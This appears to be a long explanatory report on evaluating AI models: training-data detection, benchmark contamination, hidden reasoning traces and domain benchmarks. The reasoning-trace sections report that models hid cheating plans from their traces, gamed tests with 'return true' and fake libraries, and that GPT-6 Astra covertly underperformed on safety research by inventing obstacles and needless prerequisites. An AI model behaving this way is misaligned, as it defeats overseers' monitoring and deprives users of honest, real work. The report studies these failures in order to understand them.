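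Earlier results had looked much better because of how researchers built the tests. One benchmark used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as examples of text the model had trained on, and text from after 2023 as examples it had not seen. A detector could do well by using recent dates to identify the unseen text, without any information about the model.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) removed such clues by matching the seen and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. They used OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. The best of 18 tests scored 0.68, so it ranked the unseen text above the seen one in about a third of pairs. When they deliberately mismatched the texts, some tests' scores changed by as much as 0.42.

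More computing power improves these tests only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 small models on different subsets of a dataset to learn how each text affects a model that trains on it. Under normal training conditions, the score stayed below 0.7. Repetition made more difference, raising the score from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained one model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) accordingly treats membership as the number of times a text appears in the training data, instead of a yes or no, and cites evidence that detectors of memorised text are near chance on sequences that appear only once.

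Outside tests are improving somewhat. In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it as input and found that training text kept its details much longer than unseen text did. Adding this signal improved nearly every test they tried. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it roughly doubled the share of training texts that the weakest tests detected, though the doubled share may still be low.

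*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a much better test would not prove that a model was trained on a particular text. Measuring how often a test raises a false alarm requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the text, and outsiders can't retrain it to find out. The paper recommends planning ahead. For example, a publisher could put a random number in an article before releasing it, then check whether the model assigns that number a higher probability than the alternatives. With 1,000 equally likely numbers, the real one would rank first by luck at most once in 1,000 times.

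Researchers also accept long word-for-word extraction as proof that a passage was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long passage it never saw. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) weakens this argument somewhat. It reports that a model trained on data from which certain sequences had been deleted could still complete some of them exactly.

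Outside tests of training data matter more to rightsholders than to someone delegating a task. Even if the accountant knew for certain that the Polish VAT act was in the training data, they would still need to ask the model some VAT questions, because models often fail to recall what they have stored.

### Searching open training data

A few models have public training data, so nobody has to infer what it contains. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of it in about 4.5 seconds on average. The search is fast because the tool has a sorted index of every position in the data, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

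The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the user could open a matching document to see which website it came from. In another, OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tool found one of its calculations, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, in the post-training data.

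Liu and colleagues warn that a match is neither the cause of an answer nor evidence that it is true. The model may have learned the fact from other pages that put it differently, and the matching page may be wrong. Exact matching also fails easily. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace is much worse than a rival method at finding the source of code snippets longer than 15 tokens whose variables have been renamed. So a model may have copied licensed code even if a developer finds no match.

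The goal of training-data attribution is to establish what caused an answer. The standard measure of a training example's influence is how much the model's error on a given question would change if the model were retrained without that example. Retraining for every example is infeasible, so researchers use approximations, but Liu and colleagues consider that the classical ones require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

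It isn't clear that users want training data attribution. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten practitioners, then surveyed 31 model developers, and concluded that the people who need attribution are mainly developers. They recruited the interviewees from their own network and only four were users, so the evidence is weak. But the conclusion is plausible, because a developer can remove a bad batch of training examples, whereas a user can only pick another model.

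### Asking the model

Language models give poor answers to questions about their own training data. Willison (2023), in *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, recalls that Google's Bard told someone its training data included Gmail, which Google firmly denied. As Willison explains elsewhere, a model's training text has to exist before the model does, so it can't contain a description of that model. The model can draw on what people wrote about its predecessors, or on information its developer supplied in later training or in its instructions.

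Pęzik and colleagues also compared the cutoff dates that models gave for themselves with the measured dates. Of the 34 models with a measurable drop, 21 gave a date earlier than their last drop, at least ten of them by more than a year. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff. All four Llama models gave the date that Meta publishes, probably because Meta had supplied it, but their measured cutoffs were earlier. A model that repeats its developer's date gives the user no independent evidence of its cutoff.

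Models do somewhat better when asked about one fact at a time. Qian and colleagues offered four possible values for each fact and had the model state whether it knew the answer or was guessing. GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the facts from the period its knowledge covers, but it got 75% of those right, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but picked the right figure, $55.51. For the period after its cutoff, it correctly denied knowing any of the facts.

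Other models made the more dangerous error of claiming knowledge they lacked. Llama 3.3 claimed to know 22% of the facts from the period after its accuracy had fallen to chance. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of all the facts, yet scored only 36–37% on the harder ones. Users who believe the Qwen models' claims will accept many wrong answers, whereas believing GPT-5's denials will make them miss some chances to delegate. The multiple-choice format probably raises every model's score, since picking the right figure from four is easier than producing it unaided.

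### Does knowing the data predict ability?

The argument that disclosing training data would help users assumes that models give better answers on subjects with more training text. There is good evidence of this for recalling facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question and found that accuracy rose with the count. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern for tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure was the same.

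Later work supports the result for facts. *NanoKnow* (2026) used nanochat, a small model with open training data, and grouped questions by how many training documents contained the answer. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. Accuracy still generally rose with frequency when the model had a text to consult, so retrieval did not remove the effect. Studies reviewed in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) report that the problem persists in larger models.

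It is hard to measure how often a person or thing appears in training data. Searches for a name miss pages that refer to the person in some other way, and *LMEnt* (2025) gets more accurate counts by tracking mentions regardless of wording. Outsiders can't count mentions in the training data of closed models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge and had to use frequencies from a public dataset as a stand-in, so its findings about exposure are only associations.

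A user can do the same thing informally. The accountant can guess that the web has far more on American tax law than on Polish tax law, and expect the model to recall American tax law better. A developer's disclosure adds to that guess only where the training data differs from the public web, for instance because the developer licensed a legal database or filtered out Polish text.

Reasoning weakens the link but does not remove it. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored. McCoy's group repeated its tests on o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024). o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text. There is much less direct evidence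 on models that can search the web.

The link should weaken further when an ability comes from outside the bulk of the training text. OLMo 2's post-training data is 1.6 billion of its 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 0.03%, yet OLMoTrace found the step from the mathematics competition there. A breakdown of the whole dataset by subject, like the one IBM published for Granite, would barely show this data even if it were perfectly accurate. In training with automatic grading, the model learns partly from its own attempts, which no list of collected sources would include. Developers can also have one model write thousands of practice problems for another, so a subject that is rare on the web may be common in training.

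With retrieval, the relevant text is supplied with the question, so success depends more on finding the right page and reading it properly. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool may still fail to recognise that a question depends on the date, or may get incomplete results. A model that can run code doesn't need to have seen a sum before to calculate it. The amount of Polish text in the training data should therefore matter a good deal when the model answers the accountant's questions from memory, and less when it checks an invoice against a statute the accountant has pasted in.

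### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. The model may then get them right from memory and do worse on new questions of the same kind. Suppose a model scores 84%, but half the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right. It got only 68% of the other half right. In the 60-minute example, a user who can't check the output and relies on the published score would expect to gain 12 minutes per task, but would actually lose 36.

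Forecasting tests show how large the effect can be. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume it was the last day of the previous month and to predict the next economic figure. For the period before its training cutoff, the model labelled 99% of its answers as predictions and got 83% of all its answers right. After the cutoff, it got 39% right. The later figures may have been somewhat harder to predict, but the 83% still badly overstates the model's forecasting skill. Jia cites a similar result for five trading systems built on language models, whose risk-adjusted returns fell by 51–62% once the test period went past the model's cutoff.

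Membership inference is somewhat useful here. Shi and colleagues found that curated mathematics problems, including ones from the GSM8K benchmark, were much easier to detect than other training text. But their tests require the model's word probabilities, and a search for exact wording would miss a translated or paraphrased question. Developers are far better placed to check, but none of those in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed the overlap.

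A contaminated score may still be accurate, since the model might have answered the same questions correctly without having seen them, but the user can't tell. This also affects the trial of 50 past tax questions suggested earlier for the accountant. If the questions came from published exam papers with answer keys, 45 right answers would be weaker evidence than they appear. Unpublished questions from the firm's own files would be better, as would questions about rulings issued after the model's release, with web search switched off.

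## What users see of a model's reasoning

An accountant can test a model on unpublished questions about Polish tax to learn how often it answers correctly, but the test won't show whether the model has misread the invoice it is working on today. The model's reasoning trace might reveal that, but most commercial products show users only a summary of the trace or nothing.

### What each product shows

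Developers who use Claude through the API can't get the full trace under any display setting, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. They can get a summary written by a different model. On newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, they have to request the summary, or the response has an empty field in its place. A setting in beta returns only the short progress updates that some models write between actions, such as a note that the model has found the fault in a program and is about to edit a file.

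The summaries from at least one newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, are also less detailed. They are condensed from the first word, whereas on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models the first few lines are fuller. Anthropic describes those lines as particularly helpful to developers refining their instructions. On several recent models, a developer who asks for the internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal.

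*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the controls that AI vendors offer, lists a display mode called "enabled" that returned Claude's full reasoning in May 2026. In Anthropic's guide, "enabled" is a setting that turns reasoning on, so listing it as a display mode may be a mistake.

People who download and run gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, get the whole reasoning trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises them to show their own users a summary instead, as ChatGPT and the OpenAI API do. In those two commercial products, a second model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. The API also reports how many tokens the model used for reasoning. *Beyond Training* lists Agent Studio, a console in Google's cloud service for developers, which displays the model's thinking beside the response.

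A chat app's designers choose how much of the model's reasoning users see. If a company builds a customer-service assistant on a recent Claude model and keeps the default setting, its customers see no reasoning, even though the model may have produced pages of it. Users also can't assume that text labeled "thinking" is the model's full reasoning, because Anthropic uses that label for text that another model has condensed.

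*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's output is hidden from users. Under three different sets of instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, wrote a legal assessment of each, and predicted whether the court found a violation. Depending on the instructions, it averaged between 1,709 and 3,550 tokens of hidden reasoning and between 963 and 1,341 tokens of visible answer. Hidden reasoning made up 56–74% of the billed output tokens. Summaries of the hidden reasoning did little to make up for the missing text. Half were empty under the simplest instructions, and 20% and 7% under the other two.

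Anthropic also charges for the full reasoning, whether or not it returns a summary. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 3,550 hidden tokens for one legal question cost about 3.6 cents, and the hidden tokens for a million such questions cost $35,500. The customer can't check the bill by counting the words they received.

### Why developers hide traces

Developers withhold reasoning traces partly to prevent distillation, in which a commercial rival trains its own model on another model's output. Traces are useful for this because they contain the working as well as the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept this as a legitimate reason for reluctance to disclose them. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for that release.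 A developer can't easily tell a rival's account from an ordinary customer's, so keeping traces from rivals tends to mean keeping them from everyone.

Developers also worry about misuse. A model's reasoning may include dangerous information even if the final answer leaves it out. OpenAI adds that a trace can reveal private instructions from the business that built the app. These are good reasons to filter traces, but weaker reasons to withhold the reasoning behind a VAT calculation. A developer would need a very reliable filter, though, to release such reasoning while blocking dangerous or private material.

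Traces can also be too long to be very useful. The 3,550 tokens in the legal study are roughly 2,700 English words, which take about 11 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That is more than half of the 20-minute check in the running example, and traces for harder tasks can run to tens of thousands of words. Most people would prefer a summary if they could rely on it. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but users can't check this because they never see the full trace. A summary that preserves the key ideas may also omit the detail that explains a mistake, such as a tax year the model assumed. Raina's group declined to grade OpenAI's summaries because it considered them at best compressed and possibly unfaithful.

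The remaining reason for hiding traces is to keep them accurate. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* covers experiments from March 2025 in which OpenAI researchers penalised a model during training for "bad thoughts", such as plans to cheat on a task. The model learned to leave those thoughts out of the trace and kept cheating. If customers read every trace, a developer would be tempted to train its models to write traces that look competent and polite, which would make the traces worse evidence of what the model did. Hiding them removes some of that temptation.

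Users benefit from reasoning traces only if somebody else reads them on their behalf. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the traces and publish five measures, including how readable and how faithful the traces are. They found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published some of these measures, but none had published all five. Even all five would describe the model only in general, so an accountant using the model would still not know what went wrong with a particular invoice.

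Hidden traces affect developers mainly by making debugging harder. Suppose an invoice checker rejects a valid invoice because it read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. A developer who can see the trace might spot this in a minute. Otherwise, they have to guess at possible causes and rerun the invoice, changing one thing each time.

Users could switch to an open-weight model and read its full reasoning trace, but this is worthwhile only if the model is good enough. In the running example, a user who checks every output gains 60p − 20 minutes per task, where p is the model's success rate. If the full trace cut the check from 20 minutes to 15, the user would gain another five minutes, the same as from a success rate about eight percentage points higher. The accountant should therefore prefer the open-weight model only if its success rate on Polish tax questions is within about eight points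 of that of the best model with a hidden trace.

### Testing whether a trace is faithful

That comparison assumes that the trace is a reasonable guide to what the model did. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates two things a reader might want to learn from it. One is the process, meaning the steps the model took or the topics it considered, such as whether it applied a certain theorem. The other is influence, meaning why the model gave its answer. A trace can describe the process accurately but leave out an important influence.

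The best-known test of influence comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Researchers ask a model a test question, and it answers C. They ask again with a hint in the prompt that points to A. If the model now answers A, the hint probably changed its answer, although researchers have to allow for answers that would have changed between runs anyway. They then count how many of the traces for the switched answers mention the hint.

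*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Someone reading Claude's traces would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in three out of four of these cases.

In another experiment, Chen's group rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up arguments for the wrong answer instead of writing that they were following the hint. This is worse for users than an omission, because reading such a trace carefully may make them more confident in a wrong answer.

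One reasonable objection to counting mentions is that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them, as Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in a July 2026 paper described by Exame. A hint towards answer A might lead a model to consider A first, find a decent argument for it and stop there. The argument would then be a real part of how the model reached its answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures.

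I think this objection works well for whether the trace describes the model's process, but less well for whether it shows what influenced the answer. If the model considered A first because of the hint, the trace may describe its steps accurately, but the reader still doesn't know that the answer would have been different without the hint. Both models are from early 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be treated as rates for current models.

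The accountant can run a version of this experiment without seeing a reasoning trace. People often put hints in their requests, such as "I think this expense is deductible". The accountant can ask the same question several times with that remark, several times without it, and several times with the opposite remark. If the answers change to match the remark, the model's agreement is not independent support for the accountant's view.

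### Reasoning that is never written down

A trace may also be incomplete because the model did some of the work without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested this on 13 models by turning off the trace and inserting meaningless filler, such as a list of animals, before the model gave its answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them. The tasks were multiplying large numbers, multi-step arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code.

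The filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. A model performs calculations for every token it processes, so extra tokens may help by allowing more computation, regardless of their content. But some kinds of filler helped one model and not another, and with Qwen3-235B, the kinds that did most harm when the prompt contained no worked examples gave the best results when it contained five or ten. In one multiplication test, the benefit remained even when the researchers blocked the filler's access to the question, so the model can't have been using the filler to work on that question. All the problems were artificial, and the filler helped much less than ordinary written reasoning does.

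Baherwani and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Boppana and colleagues could identify a model's final answer from its internal activity long before a reader could identify it from the trace. The later steps in such a trace may look like deliberation even though the answer is already settled.

Models can now do far more reasoning without writing it down than they could a year ago. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measures this with mathematics problems, which it rates by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any working. No model the institute had tested earlier got beyond about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the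 institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models do better without a trace when pre-training has made them better at predicting text. Nearly every developer is trying to improve that kind of prediction, so models will probably keep getting better at working without a trace, even if nobody sets out to make traces less informative. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles further evidence of the same link and calls on all the leading developers to publish how much their models can do without a trace, as OpenAI has.

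Changes to a model's design can have the same effect. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets models do more work before they produce each token of the trace. The press has reported that Astra uses a "looped" design of this kind, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A model with a more radical design would do all its reasoning internally. The 25 experts whom UK AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

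Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their traces. OpenAI tests this by instructing a model to write its reasoning in a particular way and checking whether it complies. For medium-length traces, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The models were following explicit instructions, so the figures don't measure how often they alter their traces in ordinary use. Still, traces are weaker evidence now that models have more control over what goes into them.

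The decline is uneven. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon's traces are harder to monitor than those of its earlier models, but still describes them as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

One of OpenAI's findings about Astra is closer to everyday delegation. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety research tasks Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. They then built a test with matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as improving AI capabilities.

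In most of the sessions where the researchers noticed the problem, the trace contained no obvious decision to do worse. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, sees no evidence that the model was acting strategically. He thinks it may treat such tasks as dubious and avoid refusing them openly. Either way, a user who read the trace would probably have concluded that the task was hard. Most users don't delegate safety research, and it isn't clear whether other topics have a similar effect. Still, if a model reports an obstacle on an important task, it is worth checking that the obstacle exists.

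### Using a trace to check a task

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) nevertheless reports that reading a model's trace can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs. The Decoder describes two cases from the March 2025 experiments in which a user who saw only the test results would have accepted the model's work. In one, a model that was supposed to write a complex function inserted "return true" after noting that the tests only checked whether the program finished. In the other, a model that had to work around a data-analysis library built an empty imitation of it and replaced 19 project files until the tests passed.

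More ordinary faults can appear in the same way. The accountant might read that the model assumed the 2023 tax rates or mistook a quarterly figure for an annual one. The model might also have planned to look up the current statute, failed to open the page and relied on memory instead, or it might have decided to check a total and not done so. The final answer may omit these faults. In the system card for GPT-6.2, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that both versions were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

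For some of these faults, a record of the model's tool use is better evidence than the trace. When a model uses a tool that the developer supplies, such as a search of a legal database, the developer's software runs the search and can record it. That record shows whether the model requested the statute and what the search returned. It doesn't depend on the model's account of what it did, and it is available even when the trace is hidden.

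A visible fault in a model's reasoning trace is stronger evidence about whether the answer is right than a clean trace is. Suppose a model succeeds on 85% of tasks, and the user spots a fault in the traces of 40% of its failures and 5% of its successes. These figures are invented, and the real ones will vary by task. If the user finds a fault, the chance that the answer is right drops from 85% to about 41%. If they find none, it rises only to 90%.

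Both results fall between the 33% and 92% cut-offs of the running example, so neither would change the decision of a user who can check the output. The trace helps that user only if it shortens the check by showing where to look.

Reading the trace can be more useful to people who can't check the output, such as someone who needs a letter translated. They may still notice from the trace that the model has taken "bill" to mean a proposed law when they meant an invoice. If they accept every translation, they gain an average of 15 minutes per task. If they reject the ones with a visible fault, they gain about 27. Reading a trace of 3,550 tokens would take 11 of the extra 12 minutes, so it would barely be worthwhile for long traces. A good summary could preserve most of the benefit if it included the misreading.

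Users might have another model read the trace for them, but seeing the trace can make that model miss more problems. Exame reports a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. The reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI has not explained the difference or stated how many records were involved, so the result may be unusual. A plausible justification in the trace may have persuaded the reviewer. UK AISI also warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Before using a model as a reviewer, a developer could test it on outputs with known errors, with and without the traces, to see which way it catches more.

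Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the reasoning is faithful, because the user can check it directly. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude finds the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The summary shows 1,071 divided by 462, leaving 147, then 462 divided by 147, leaving 21, which divides 147 exactly. Anyone can verify these steps, and they establish that the answer is 21 even if the model reached it in some other way. An accountant can likewise check a tax calculation that cites the relevant rule and shows each sum, and can ask for that working in the answer instead of relying on the trace.

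This doesn't work for tasks that depend on judgment. In the human rights study, three law students rated the model's written assessments from 1 to 5 for how comprehensively they covered each legal step. Detailed instructions from a legal expert raised the average from 3.95 to 4.45, but the model predicted the court's decision correctly in 17 of the 22 cases with those instructions and 18 without them. Always predicting a violation would also have been correct in 17. A thorough assessment therefore didn't guarantee a correct prediction, although 22 cases are too few to rule out a modest link between good reasoning and correct predictions.

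Faithfulness matters most for tasks where readers can't confirm the answer by following the steps. If a model recommends one job applicant over another, every reason it gives may be true of both people, and the trace may not mention that the choice depended on a name or a university. An employer would learn more by changing those details, running the comparison several times and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

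## Measuring what models know in each domain

Training data and reasoning traces are indirect evidence of how often a model will succeed. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or grading rules, measure success directly. But a benchmark result is a good guide only for users whose tasks resemble those in the test. Most headline scores also average over many subjects.

### How AA-Omniscience works

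AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how many facts a model can recall in different subjects and how often it answers wrongly instead of declining. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

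An AI agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or deleted the flawed ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last edited, since knowing that date has little to do with knowing Python.

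The company also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard, so scores probably understate how well a model does on ordinary questions. A model that gets 60% on this set might get nearly all of an accountant's routine questions right.

Models answer from memory, without search or other tools, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. In one question, models must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

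The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets zero. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The model answered the rest partially or not at all. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

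The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. For this version, the company removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, and corrected ambiguous ones.

### Results from autumn 2026

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. In late October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

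These rates don't show how much each model knows. The leading main scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 54 for Carbon, 48 for Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The share of questions a model got right is (s + h)/(1 + h), where s is the main score divided by 100 and h is the hallucination rate. The figures below are calculated with this formula and are approximate because the published scores and rates are rounded.

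| Model and effort | Questions right | Questions wrong | Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but it was wrong more than four times as often as Carbon. Argon had an error rate of 4%, but it answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1. Its main score was not among the top three, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right.

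Hallucination rates can change a lot between releases, so users shouldn't assume that a company's models will keep the same rate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. The later rise to 59% may partly reflect the revised questions. A newer model can also hallucinate more than its predecessor. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark's main measure, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

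### Choosing between knowledge and restraint

Two hypothetical models each face 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and answers 59% of the rest incorrectly, which comes to about 24 wrong answers and 16 abstentions. Model B gets 45 right and answers 4% of the rest incorrectly, which comes to about two wrong answers and 53 abstentions. About 71% of the answers A gives are right, compared with about 96% of B's.

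Suppose, as in the 60-minute example, that a success saves 60 minutes and an unnoticed failure wastes 240, and that an abstention neither saves nor wastes time. A user who can't check the answers loses an average of 22 minutes per question with A and gains 22 with B. If a five-minute check catches every error, A becomes the better choice, with an average gain of 32 minutes per question compared with 25 for B. A remains better as long as the check takes less than about 16 minutes.

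Model A therefore suits tasks where a wrong answer is quick to spot, such as suggesting a fix for a program that has good tests, or naming a court case that the user will look up anyway. Model B is better for a customer-service system whose replies nobody reviews, or for a patient asking whether two medicines are safe together.

In the benchmark's main score, a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, and B wins by 43 to 36. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might halve the penalty, in which case A would win by 48 to 44. In the 60-minute example, a wrong answer counts four times as much as a right one, and B wins by 37 to −36. Anyone with the counts of right and wrong answers can recalculate the score with a penalty that fits their own work.

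### What an average conceals

In the original results, no model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Newer models have replaced all of these. For current models, Artificial Analysis publishes a chart that marks the best score in each domain in green and the worst in red. The chart helps users choose between models, but a model marked green could still have a success rate too low for users to delegate tasks to it without checking the results.

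Models' scores also vary within each domain. The website Aigazine, a weak source, reported scores by programming language in early 2026, and the gaps were large. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56 on questions about Python and 50 on JavaScript, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 34 on Python and 56 on JavaScript. A JavaScript developer who relied on an average score for software engineering could have picked the weaker model for that language.

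Sample size limits how finely anyone can divide the results. A set of 3,000 questions spread over the original 42 topics has about 71 per topic, so a topic score of 60% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The public sample of the original benchmark had only 600 questions, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using it for results by domain.

Choosing a model by domain sometimes makes little difference. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis published indices for six professional fields, including law, healthcare, and finance and accounting. Claude Fable 5 came first in all six, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, but the order below the top models changed considerably from field to field. Users willing to pay for Fable 5 did not need the breakdown, which was more useful for choosing among cheaper models. In strategy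 and operations, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03 per task and Fable 5 cost $3.48, though Fable 5 scored 12 points higher.

Averages also mix different abilities. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but Opus got 58% of the knowledge questions right and Astra got 50%. The company's Intelligence Index combines this test with eight others, and six models each lead at least one of the nine.

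The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, about the same as the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at its maximum. The high score costs about ten times as much per task ($10.04 against $0.98). Someone who picks Opus because it tops the ranking but runs it at low effort to save money won't get the performance that the ranking measured.

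Two reputable averages can also rank the same models differently. GPT-6 Astra is seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on the Intelligence Index, but Argon led 68.9% to 63.1% on the index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* in early October. The two indexes use different tests and weights, so both could be correct.

### Coverage by language

Most of this evidence concerns English. Jackson and colleagues wrote all their questions in English, and many of their sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. The Intelligence Index is also mainly in English. Artificial Analysis reports multilingual tests separately, including Global-MMLU-Lite, a version of an older exam-style test of general knowledge called MMLU.

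A good score in Polish on such a test is evidence that the model can understand Polish and use general knowledge in it, but much weaker evidence that the model knows Polish tax law. The model may also know the law in one language but fail to recall it in another.

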